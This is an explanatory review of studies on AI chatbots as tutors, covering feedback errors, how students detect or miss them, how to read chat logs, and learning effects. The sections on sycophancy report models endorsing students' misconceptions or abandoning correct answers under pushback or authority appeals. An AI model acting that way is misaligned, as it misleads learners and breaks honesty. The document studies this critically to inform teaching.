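A chatbot can explain an answer wrongly even when it has been given the correct solution. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examines GPT-4's feedback on a mock exam that 70 statistics students at the University of Munich took in January 2024. GPT-4 received each question, the student's answer and the instructor's solution, and wrote individual feedback. One researcher read all 2,389 feedback messages, and a colleague checked the ones that looked faulty. They found at least one error in 167 messages (7%), counting anything that might confuse a first-semester student as an error.

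About 11% of GPT-4's feedback on wrong answers contained an error, compared with less than 3% of its feedback on correct answers. The errors were concentrated in a few questions. One question about quartiles produced 34 of them, because GPT-4 kept using a table from earlier in the exam. Another produced 30, because GPT-4 treated a variable that recorded whether a household had children as the number of children.

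Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students can easily spot from those they can hardly spot. The easily spotted errors mostly cause frustration. They include English words in German feedback and a rejected answer of 0.3021 euros where the instructor's solution had 30 cents. The harder ones to spot are fluent but wrong explanations of a concept. In eight messages, for example, GPT-4 explained an ordinal variable, whose categories have an order (such as school grades), as if it were nominal, with unordered categories (such as eye colour). A first-semester student is unlikely to notice this error.

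This distinction is the researchers' own judgement, as they did not ask students which errors they had noticed. An error that a lecturer spots easily may be harder to spot for a student unsure of regression, who might well abandon a correct interpretation after reading that 0.3021 euros is wrong. In a survey at the end of term, 93% of respondents rated the feedback as rather or very useful, which suggests that few felt misled.

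### Agreeing with the student's guess

In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) measured how much a student's guess changes a model's answer. Five OpenAI models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test that covers 57 subjects. Each model answered every question once without any added text and four more times with a line from an imaginary student. In two versions, the student asked about a single option ("Is it …?"), which was right in one version and wrong in the other. In the other two, the student hesitated between two options, which included the right answer in only one version.

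GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, chose the right answer 68% of the time when the student gave no hint. Its accuracy rose by almost 15 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned only wrong ones. GPT-4o was much steadier, and its accuracy varied by at most about 8 points depending on what the student said. GPT-4.1, though newer and generally more capable than GPT-4o, was easier to sway.

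To check that the models were following the student, Arvin counted how often they changed their answers. In 6.2% of cases, GPT-4.1 switched to an option the student had mentioned, and in only 1.7% it switched to some other option. In one example, GPT-4.1-nano gave the correct option, B, a probability of 63.7% without a hint. When the student asked about C, the probability of B fell to 1% and that of C rose to 98.9%.

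So students who already have the right idea get better answers than students who need correcting. But the experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because the models could reply only with a letter. A model that works through the question first is more likely to detect a wrong guess.

#### Newer models under pressure

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, in short conversations that allowed full replies. A simulated student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor replies again. The researchers counted a failure when the tutor's last reply endorsed the misconception or substantially blurred the correction. This happened in 14.1% of 4,529 conversations. The rate depended on how the student pushed back:

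| What the student does | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cites notes, a textbook or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asks the tutor not to call the answer wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Defends the idea with advanced but misplaced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |

The overall figure is probably too low. The same two models also judged the replies, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own. The judges disagreed about 530 replies, and when the researchers read these, they counted 520 as failures. They also reread 98 replies that both judges had passed and found 10 more failures. If that sample is typical, the true rate is above 20%. It is less clear how many of the failures were caused by the pressure, because the researchers scored only the last reply. A tutor that had accepted the misconception from the start would count the same as one that gave in.

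A student's doubts can also lead a chatbot to reject correct work. *Educational Sycophancy in Multi-Turn Student Interactions with Large Language Models* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, tested eleven models on simulated school maths conversations. When students doubted correct reasoning, the models tended to diagnose a misconception that wasn't there. After a model had answered correctly, an appeal to authority was especially likely to make it switch to the student's wrong answer. Pushback that gave reasons did the least harm.

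When a chatbot gives in to pushback, the transcript contains both its first answer and its revised one. Sycophancy towards a student's opening guess can't be detected from the transcript alone, because it contains no answer given without the guess. A teacher who suspects it can use Arvin's method and put the question to the same chatbot in several new conversations, some with the student's guess and some without. Several are necessary because a chatbot's replies vary. The result is only suggestive if the company has updated the model since.

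### Do students notice?

Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how learners respond to a chatbot's errors in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes the method. The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics the learners were studying. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems. They could consult the chatbot as they liked, along with an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and participants could earn a small bonus for using it.

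On average, learners had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, while a group whose chatbot made no errors got 60–66% of them right.

Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, so 15% could understate how many noticed. But participants had instructions and a financial incentive to look for errors, which students at home don't have. The practice scores partly measure how often people applied a false answer directly to a problem. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed participants' learning and their confidence in their own ability. The study was quasi-experimental, so it lacked the full protection of random assignment, but a gap of more than 30 points is hard to attribute to differences between the groups.

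Many participants missed errors because they checked a reply only if it conflicted with something they already knew, which works poorly for beginners. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Participants who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported its errors more often.

Participants with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. When the chatbot made errors, practice scores fell most for women and for participants who knew less about statistics. According to Stevens News, lead researcher Tiffany Li suggests that instructors might withhold the chatbot when students are first learning a concept and introduce it later, such as for test preparation.

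#### Evidence from medical students

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement over no explanation. A trial of this size could have missed a modest benefit from correct explanations.

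Experience seems to protect people from being misled by AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which AI explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. Early-stage medical students lack that protection. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) found that students whose own diagnoses were weakest gained the most from AI, but students did not reliably tell helpful advice from harmful advice.

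Results were more encouraging in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, where students with a language model made more accurate diagnoses than either unaided students or the model alone. To do better than the model, they must have overruled some of its wrong answers. A chatbot that is usually right can improve students' overall results even if they miss many of its errors.

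#### When all the feedback is wrong

One trial seems to contradict the Stevens result. In 2025, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to one of four groups (*When LLMs Hallucinate*). On twelve maths problems, three groups received AI feedback, which was always right for one group, wrong half the time for another and always wrong for the third. The fourth group received no feedback. Both the group whose feedback was always right and the group whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly more than the group without feedback, but the group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not.

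This is probably because learners noticed the errors. Those given entirely wrong feedback spent more time on the tasks and were more confused, and learners generally rated the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained. Steinbach and colleagues suggest this made them think harder about the maths. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback. The final test used the same questions as the first, so the gains may not carry over to new problems.

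Few students will use a chatbot that is always wrong. Incorrect content appeared in about a tenth of the *EduWild* conversations, and students have less reason to suspect an error when the answers around it are good. The Stevens experiment is closer to ordinary use in that respect, and its results are more worrying.

### Do warnings and shorter answers help?

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested such a notice on 252 seventh-grade pupils at a school in Tokyo, who were practising systems of linear equations. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave them hints. Some pupils read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others saw only an instruction to read his messages carefully.

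The warned pupils asked for more hints, averaging 1.09 per step compared with 0.75 for the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time spent on each step. It is a little odd that pupils asked for more help from a source they had just heard was unreliable. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that some may have wanted to clarify a hint they doubted, and others may have become less sure of their own work.

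The experiment doesn't show whether a warning helps anyone catch an error, because Maddox's hints were all fixed in advance and contained none. Kıyak and colleagues came closer to testing this in a trial where medical students received feedback they believed came from ChatGPT. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* reports that standard warnings did not meaningfully change the students' diagnoses. The students already gave the advice unusually little weight, so the warnings may have had little room to reduce that weight further.

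In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) instead changed the chatbot's replies, testing one version that wrote less and another that always expressed uncertainty. Learners with the briefer chatbot were better at detecting errors that involved a logical fallacy, presumably because gaps in an argument are easier to see in a short reply. They did not consult other resources more often.

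Learners who used the chatbot that expressed uncertainty adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. A chatbot that expresses doubt about every answer doesn't help learners decide which ones to check, so they may distrust the good ones too. Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's expressions of uncertainty have to become more credible. That would require a chatbot to express more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong.

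Teachers who write a chatbot's instructions can easily ask for short replies, which the evidence mildly supports. The evidence gives them no good reason to rely on a warning notice.

### Tracing an error to its source

When a teacher finds a false statement in a student's messages or homework, the transcript can often show where it came from. The method has three steps:

1. Find the first message that contains the false claim, including paraphrases of it.
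2. Note who wrote that message, and whether the writer stated the claim or only asked about it.
3. Look for a later message in which the student uses the claim, preferably on a new problem.

In the second step, it is best to record both who introduced a false claim and who endorsed it. If a student asks "Why is the shorter decimal always bigger?", the claim came from the student. If the student asks "Is the shorter decimal bigger?" and the chatbot says yes, the student mentioned the claim first, but the chatbot led the student to believe what had been only a guess.

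The third step separates a claim that the student merely received from one that the student took over. Copying the chatbot's sentence into an assignment is weak evidence of belief, since students can copy what they don't understand. Applying the claim to new numbers is much stronger. The five kinds of error leave different patterns:

| Kind of error | Where the false claim first appears | What to look for next |
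|---|---|---|
| False content | Chatbot's message | The student repeats or uses the claim |
| Right answer, wrong reason | Chatbot's explanation | The student applies the reason to a new problem |
| Mistake confirmed | Student's message | The student makes the same mistake again, perhaps with more confidence |
| Correct answer marked wrong | Chatbot's verdict | The student abandons a correct method |
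| Agreement with a guess | Student's question or suggestion | The chatbot answers differently when nobody offers the guess |

#### The decimals transcript

The decimals transcript contains two false claims, and a teacher has to trace the source of each separately. One, that 0.35 is bigger than 0.4, came from the student, who wrote it in turn 1, before the chatbot had written anything.

In turn 2, the chatbot introduces the claim that the decimal with fewer digits is bigger. Nobody had asked about it, so the chatbot was not agreeing with a guess. In turn 3, the student applies the claim to new numbers and gets an answer that the original idea would not have produced, so the chatbot is by far the most likely source of the error. The student might have remembered the same rule from elsewhere at that moment, but a teacher would need a reason to think so.

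The two errors also call for different responses. To address the error in turn 1, the teacher needs to find out how the student thinks about decimals, but for the error in turn 3, the teacher can start by pointing out that the chatbot's rule is false. If the teacher corrects only the error in turn 3, the student may go back to the one in turn 1.

#### When a student gives up

Some false claims lead students to stop working, and these are harder to trace. Suppose a programming exercise requires students to swap the values of two numerical variables, a and b, without using a third. A student asks how, and the chatbot replies that it is impossible because the first assignment always destroys one of the values. The student writes "ok" and leaves the exercise blank.

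The task is possible. If a is 3 and b is 5, the program can swap them by setting a to a + b (8), then b to a − b (3), then a to a − b (5). The false claim that this is impossible first appears in the chatbot's message, so the first two steps work as before. If the student had opened with "This is impossible, right?", the chatbot would have been agreeing with the student's guess.

The third step is difficult because a student who believes a task is impossible has nothing more to write about it. The only sign that the student accepted the claim is a blank answer in the homework, not in the transcript. Even with both documents, a teacher would have to ask the student why the answer is blank, since the student may have run out of time or lost interest.

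### Why an unnoticed error leaves no complaint

A student who notices an error may object, ask "Are you sure?" or paste in a line from the textbook. A teacher can search transcripts for these messages. But if the student doesn't notice, the next message will be "ok thanks" or a new question, just as it would be after a correct explanation. In the decimals transcript, for example, the student is polite and cooperative even though the student's answer is wrong.

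Complaints therefore alert teachers mainly to the errors that did the least damage, because the students had already noticed them. If students reported errors at the rate in the Stevens experiment, they would report about three of every 20 errors a chatbot made. If a class reports none, the chatbot may be very good or the students very trusting, and the teacher can't tell which from the number of complaints. Comparing groups of students by their complaints would also be risky, since non-native English speakers in that experiment reported fewer errors than others who saw the same chatbot.

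Someone has to check the chatbot's messages to find the remaining errors. The most useful ones to check are those that judge a student's work or state a general rule, since a student can apply a false rule repeatedly. It also helps to compare the chatbot's replies to different students on the same question. In Munich, students could reply to their feedback, but very few did, so instructors would have received hardly any complaints. Anyone who compared a handful of the replies on the quartile question with the exam paper could have noticed that GPT-4 was using the wrong table.

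## Can a transcript show whether the student or the chatbot did the reasoning?

In turn 3 of the decimals transcript, the student applied the chatbot's false rule to new numbers, so the student and the chatbot each did part of the reasoning. If the student had instead gone back to the worksheet after turn 2, the transcript would have ended with the chatbot's explanation, and a reader couldn't tell whether the student used the rule, ignored it or never read it.

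### The reliance table

Reliance is how far a student follows a chatbot. It is appropriate when the student follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice. To judge it, a reader has to answer three questions: was the advice right, did the student follow it, and was the student's final answer right? The table shows the eight possible combinations, with names from Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*

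| Advice | Student | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | Appropriate reliance | Failed application |
| Right | Ignores it | Independent success | Inappropriate self-reliance |
| Wrong | Follows it | Serendipitous success | Inappropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Ignores it | Self-corrected success | Total failure |

With only a transcript, a reader who knows the subject can usually answer just the first question, which leaves four cells to choose from. Sometimes the student's messages show which cell applies, as in turn 3, where the student follows a wrong rule to a wrong answer (inappropriate reliance). Otherwise the reader also needs the work the student handed in.

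Even with the finished work, it can be hard to tell whether a student followed the chatbot's advice. If the chatbot writes that x = 4 and the student submits x = 4, the student may have copied the answer or worked it out beforehand. To deal with this, studies of advice often record people's decisions before the advice arrives and count how many switch. Zheng and colleagues did not record initial answers because students who are still learning a topic often have none.

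### What happened in 315 quiz conversations

Zheng and colleagues collected their data at Johns Hopkins University in fall 2023. For the first 30 minutes of some study sessions, ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, replaced the fellow student who normally led the group. The 182 students who used it had 315 conversations, each about one quiz problem in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics or public health. Teaching assistants graded the quiz answers. GPT-4o labelled whether ChatGPT's advice was correct, whether it addressed the student's question, and whether the student followed it.

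| ChatGPT's advice | Followed, answer right | Followed, answer wrong | Ignored, answer right | Ignored, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 |
| Correct but irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 |
| Wrong | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

In the largest group (66 conversations, or 20.9%), students followed correct guidance and still got the problem wrong. Appropriate reliance came next with 65 (20.6%), and in another 46 (14.6%), students ignored good advice and failed. A note under the published table gives 46 instead of 1 for students who followed correct but irrelevant advice to a wrong answer. That must be a misprint, since it would raise the total of the twelve counts from 315 to 360.

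Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not rely on ChatGPT too much, because more of them failed by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. But ChatGPT was wrong in only 56 conversations, so students had few chances to follow bad advice. They followed it 54% of the time when it was wrong and 62% of the time when it was correct and relevant, so they were not much better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

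Following good advice also helped surprisingly little. Students who followed correct and relevant advice answered 50% of the problems correctly, compared with 43% for those who ignored it. Part of the reason is that the judge compared ChatGPT's replies with the student's message, not the quiz problem, so a "correct" reply might cover only one step.

In a published example, two students ask ChatGPT for the formula that relates heat to entropy, and it correctly gives $\Delta S = Q/T$. On the quiz, one student correctly answers 100/293 and the other incorrectly answers 100/20. The second student apparently used the temperature in degrees Celsius, 20, instead of converting it to 293 kelvins as the formula requires. That conversion was the student's part of the reasoning, and the mistake appears in the quiz answer but not in the transcript.

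The researchers labelled the second student's conversation as failed application, which means the student followed the advice, but according to the explanation printed with the example, the student did not follow it. The label is hard to apply. GPT-4o agreed with human labels more than 85% of the time, but the researchers had hand-labelled only 30 conversations and used some of those as examples for the model. If each of the three labels GPT-4o gave a conversation were right 85% of the time, and the errors were independent, all three would be right in only about 61% of conversations. The broad pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the exact counts.

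### Comparing the chat with the submitted work

*Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (Shao, Feijóo-García and colleagues, 2026) compared students' chats with their finished programs. In spring 2025, students in an introductory Python course at Purdue University had one 50-minute lecture to complete a number-guessing game. They could use any chatbot, and handed in their code and their chat. Of the 146 valid submissions, 119 reused the chatbot's code word for word, and 10 had little or nothing in common with it.

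The researchers also traced the order of each student's requests. In the most common pattern, which they call simple delegation, students asked once for a complete solution and submitted it (52 students). Another 37 kept asking for complete solutions in different ways. A further 35 first asked for a complete solution, then pointed out errors or asked the chatbot to redo particular features. Only five asked for the program step by step from the start.

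The counts for the eight sequences add up to 157, although there were only 146 submissions. The study also reports 662 prompts, but its table of conversation lengths implies about 339. The larger number is the total number of labels the researchers assigned, and one prompt could have several.

A student can do a good deal of thinking before submitting a solution that matches the chatbot's. In *What the submission does not show*, Kontorovich and Wallach (2026) followed 23 first-year linear algebra students at a teacher education college in Israel and compared 59 chats with the solutions the students handed in. One student, Hanna, had to prove or disprove that any square matrix is the sum of an upper and a lower triangular matrix. She asked the chatbot what "matrix decomposition" meant, then asked about another unfamiliar term in its reply. Next, she proposed her own conjecture for the chatbot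 to check. She asked for a solution only after that, and submitted it with minor changes.

A teacher who saw only Hanna's submission would probably conclude that the chatbot had done everything. Like hers, about two thirds of the submissions were lightly revised versions of the chatbot's answer, but some of these followed long exchanges in which students explained and tested their own ideas. Another student, Maya, began with general questions about matrices. For example, she asked whether a diagonal matrix stays diagonal when multiplied by another matrix, which her assignment did not ask about.

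Kontorovich and Wallach point out that a prompt doesn't record the student's goal, how the student judged the chatbot's previous reply, or any reasoning between messages.

### RelianceScope: recording what students do with a reply

Recording the student's work as it changes can fill some of those gaps. *RelianceScope* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this in a university web programming course. Students had 20 minutes to build a to-do list app on a website with instructions, a code editor and a chatbot running on GPT-4o mini. The website saved a copy of the code with every chat message and three seconds after each change. It also made an extra record whenever a single edit added more than two characters, which usually means the student pasted something.

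The researchers divided each student's session into segments. A segment contains neighbouring messages about one piece of knowledge, such as how to add an item to a list, together with the code edits that belong to them. They then classified how the student asked for help and, separately, how the student used the reply:

| Mode | Asking for help | Using the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Pastes the instructions or asks for the code | Pastes or retypes the code, or reads it and moves on |
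| Active | Asks about a specific error or function | Adapts the code or asks what part of it means |
| Constructive | Asks for a hint or an example, or tests a hypothesis | Experiments or writes new code based on the reply |

Three ways of asking and three ways of using a reply combine to make nine patterns. If a segment showed signs of several modes, the researchers chose the one with the least reliance on the chatbot, because they expected that mode to be rarer.

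In 44% of the 427 segments analysed, which came from 79 students, the student was passive both in asking and in using the reply. In another 46%, how actively the student asked differed from how actively they used the reply, so a reader who guessed the second from the first would have been wrong almost half the time. More active questions tended to go with more active use, but the association was weak (0.09 on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means perfect). Students relied on the chatbot in much the same way whether or not they already knew the material, according to a test taken beforehand.

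Edit logs don't always show whether a student was reasoning. Reading a reply and moving on counts as passive, although a student may think hard while reading. The human coders could see the edits, yet they agreed on only 72% of labels for using the reply, compared with 84% for asking. Jin and colleagues also excluded 11 chats because the students had copied code from elsewhere, presumably from another chatbot. Someone who read only those chats could easily have thought the students were working independently.

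### What does "How do I…?" mean?

Without the finished work, a reader may try to judge a student's thinking from the type of question they ask. In *How Do I ...?*, Neagu, Messer and colleagues (2026) tested this on 6,113 student questions. Of these, 943 came from engineering students practising fluid mechanics and the rest from the StudyChat conversations, in which students worked on graded programming assignments. Eleven language models sorted the questions using four existing classification schemes, and three people sorted a sample of the engineering questions.

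Procedural questions, which ask how to do something, were the most common type in both groups. Their share was 9 to 23 percentage points higher in graded work, depending on the scheme. This difference doesn't show that students delegate more when a grade depends on the result, because the category is too broad. It includes both "what do i do" and "how do i know that the particle is at y=0", which is a question about a specific step in an argument. A separate category for requests is also broad, containing both "can u do it" and a request for flash cards.

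One of the schemes, from 1994, classifies "how" questions as deep because in conversations with human tutors they were usually about the reasoning behind a method. A student who asks a chatbot the same question may be requesting the finished work.

The human raters often disagreed. When a student asked why drag force couldn't be used in a calculation of shear stress, all three gave the question different labels under one scheme. Under another scheme, all three people and all eleven models labeled it "reason why". Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.47 among the human raters and 0.53 among the models on the same questions. The higher score shows only that the models were more consistent with each other. Both the people and the models rated messages without the surrounding conversation, so a teacher who reads the whole chat has an advantage.

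### Do features of a chat predict learning?

A teacher could manage without knowing exactly who did the reasoning if features of the chat reliably predicted what the student could do afterwards. *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama, 2026) looked for such features among ninth graders at three academic-track schools in Germany. The students practised mathematical modelling with Mistral Large 3 for about half an hour and then took a test without AI.

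An earlier test explained about 16% of the variation in pupils' scores. Adding four features of the whole session raised this to only 18%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The features were the share of messages in which pupils planned or checked their learning, the share of requests for explanations or methods, total time in the chat, and time spent viewing replies.

A change during the session was more informative. The researchers compared requests for understanding (explanations and methods) with requests for closure (answers and checks) in each half of the chat:

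$$\text{change} = (U_{\text{late}} - C_{\text{late}}) - (U_{\text{early}} - C_{\text{early}})$$

Here $U$ is the share of requests for understanding and $C$ the share of requests for closure. If three of a pupil's first four requests seek understanding but only one of the last four does, and the rest seek closure, the change is (0.25 − 0.75) − (0.75 − 0.25), or −1. The average pupil moved slightly towards closure. Pupils whose change was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.29 standard deviations higher on the unaided test (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.49).

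This is a promising result from 89 pupils, but applying it to an individual pupil would be risky. Pupils wrote about eight relevant messages on average, so one different request can change a score a lot. The measure also counts both checking one's own answer and asking for the answer as closure. And pupils who were starting to understand the topic may have asked better questions as a result.

#### High-gain and low-gain speaking practice

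He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Act Patterns in GenAI-Mediated L2 Oral Practice*, compared 70 spoken English sessions between ninth graders in China and a voice chatbot. Half the sessions came from the six learners whose speaking improved most between two tests, and half from the six who improved least. Learners' questions made up 2.1% of all coded moves by learners and the chatbot in the high-gain sessions, compared with 1.0% in the low-gain ones. Learners' requests for clarification were less common in the high-gain sessions (1.3%) than in the low-gain ones (2.5%). These requests may well mean that the learner couldn't follow the chatbot, though a teacher might take them as a sign of engagement.

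The researchers also looked at the order of moves. In 28 of the 35 high-gain sessions, the chatbot asked a question, the learner answered, and the chatbot then signalled an error and encouraged the learner to correct it. This happened in only 15 of the low-gain sessions. The total number of such corrections did not differ significantly between the groups, so their timing may have mattered.

With only twelve learners, though, one or two talkative teenagers could produce much of the difference in questions. The groups are also based on each learner's improvement over the whole programme, so the study can't show which individual sessions helped.

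#### Larger datasets, weak predictions

*StudentBench* (2026) covers 2,135 sessions in which people practised with AI tutors for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Ten more messages from a student were associated with about 0.5 more correctly solved practice problems, and ten more solved problems were associated with a gain of 3.8 percentage points on unaided tests. Together, these figures suggest that ten extra messages would correspond to a gain of only about 0.2 percentage points through extra practice. The number of solved problems is a better sign of learning than the number of messages.

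Results from the StudyChat course are mixed. McNichols and colleagues found links between types of request and exam results, but a later reanalysis gave less clear results, according to *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026). Students whose chats contained more explanations from the chatbot had higher grades on average, and those who pasted in more assignment text had lower ones. In a broader model of students' strategies and the chatbot's roles, there were no significant predictors of grades.

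Some researchers draw firmer conclusions from wording than such results allow. *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness* (2025) reports that vocational students' chats contained many short queries and "dependency phrases", and few requests for verification, and treats these patterns as an explanation for weak learning results. That explanation may be right, but a student who knows exactly what they are missing can also write a short query, and students who check answers with a textbook or a friend leave no record of it in the chat.

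### Does asking for the answer mean that a student isn't thinking?

Some evidence supports this common inference. In *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025), students who more often asked for solutions had lower exam scores, while requests for explanations had no significant association with scores. The researchers suspect that students who were already struggling used the chatbot more, which would explain at least part of the link.

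Asking for a complete solution also does little to distinguish students when nearly everyone does it. In the Purdue class, 135 of 146 students did so at least once. Those who delegated the whole task in one request scored higher on the assignment than those who barely used the chatbot's code (a median of 113 points against 103, out of 130), but the two groups' overall course grades did not differ significantly.

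Some students who ask for an answer then do the work themselves. In the *RelianceScope* study, student S37 repeatedly pasted the instructions into the chat but used the replies to write code independently. At Purdue, seven students obtained a complete solution and then restructured it, for example by changing its loops. Six others who sent only one message submitted entirely different code. At least two of these six must have asked for a full solution, because only four of all the students who sent one message asked for anything else.

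The inference also fails for students who ask thoughtful questions and then rely on the chatbot for the reasoning. Jin and colleagues found that students scored about 0.6 points lower on a ten-question test straight after the activity for each additional segment in which they asked an active question but used the reply passively. They scored about 0.4 points higher for each additional segment in which they asked a passive question but used the reply constructively. Only these two of the nine patterns had statistically significant results, and the average score was 9 out of 10, so Jin and colleagues rightly avoid firm conclusions. Still, the results don't support judging students by their questions alone.

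Good questions may also come from the assignment. For one task, Kontorovich and Wallach's students received a list of prompts that researchers consider helpful for learning, such as asking the chatbot to break a problem into simpler parts. In that task, 95% of the chats included a request for an explanation. Some students surely wanted one, but others may just have been following instructions.

Teachers can ask students what they did with a chatbot's reply. In *Relying on LLMs* (2026), computer science students annotated their own chats and then explained in interviews whether they preferred to copy the output or use it only to support their learning. Such accounts can fill in parts of the reliance table that the chat can't, though students have reason to describe their use favourably. Asking before the chat seems less useful. The German ninth graders chose their learning goals in advance,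 but these matched the help they later requested only 32.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% expected by chance.

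## Do students learn more or less when they study with a chatbot?

Students can do better work with a chatbot's help and then do worse on a test without it. Suppose the student in the decimals transcript pastes ten comparisons from a worksheet into a chatbot and copies the answers. The score of 10 out of 10 reflects the chatbot's help, so the student may still think that 0.35 is bigger than 0.4 and get similar comparisons wrong on an unaided test. The student has also missed the practice the worksheet was meant to provide, and so may end up behind a classmate who got six out of ten alone.

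A chatbot can also help. A student who asks why 0.4 is bigger and gets a correct explanation may learn more in ten minutes than a classmate stuck on a textbook page. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, combined the results of 14 other experiments and found a modest average gain in test scores of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). However, one of the best-known experiments found a loss.

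### The Turkish high school experiment

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey. The researchers ran the experiment in autumn 2023 with GPT-4, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025.

Students had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their textbook and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot, instructed to help with the problem and follow the student's requests. The rest had a chatbot that gave hints. Its instructions also contained the correct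 solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an order never to give the full solution.

The table shows the average scores implied by the estimates in the study's preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Compared with students who used neither chatbot, practice scores were 48% higher with the plain chatbot and 127% higher with the hint-giving one. On the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used neither, a difference of 5.4 percentage points, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The hint-giving version prevented this loss, but its users learned no more than classmates with a textbook, despite their higher practice scores.

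The students with the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving one thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

#### Wrong answers or copied answers?

The plain chatbot was often wrong. The researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51% of the time, with reasoning errors in 42% of its answers and arithmetic errors in 8%.

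Students may have done worse on the exam because the chatbot taught them false maths, or because they let it do their practice for them. Bastani and colleagues favour the second explanation. When the chatbot made reasoning errors on a practice problem, students scored lower on that problem but not significantly lower on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much, although students should find those easier to catch. Both results suggest that students copied answers without reading them closely.

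The chat logs fit this explanation. Students with the plain chatbot mostly asked for the answer. Students with the hint-giving chatbot sent more messages per problem, and over the four sessions they increasingly asked for help or tried their own answers.

The evidence that copying caused the exam loss is good but not conclusive. For problems that the plain chatbot always got right, the same analysis estimates a loss of 3.5 percentage points, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no loss. The Stevens experiment with planted errors found that errors can harm learning in other settings. A leading model of late 2026 would get nearly all of these school problems right, which would remove most of the false maths but also make copying more rewarding.

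### The Middlebury experiment

Contractor and Reyes found a learning gain with an ordinary chatbot. In spring 2025, they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly selected some students to be allowed to use AI and gave them a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. The others could search the web but not use AI. All the students then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, without help or advance notice, they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay.

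Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 standard deviations) and 3.9 points higher on a second test a week later (0.21). The gain shrank by nearly half in points but only a quarter in standard deviations because scores on the second test were less spread out.

Both figures are open to doubt. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it reduces the immediate gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, but its result is less certain statistically (p = 0.068). If access to AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one measured in about 7% of such experiments.

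Both groups studied for about the same time, so the AI group learned more per minute. These students spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. Their unaided essays a week later were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations, though this too could be due to chance (p = 0.083).

#### Sorting students by their chat logs

A research assistant read the ChatGPT logs and sorted the students who had used AI by how they used it. In 61% of cases the AI worked with the student, for example by explaining concepts. In 9% it did the work for the student, usually by drafting the essay, and in 27% it did both. The remaining 3% of logs were off-topic. An LLM judge's labels matched the research assistant's 87% of the time on whether the AI had done work for the student.

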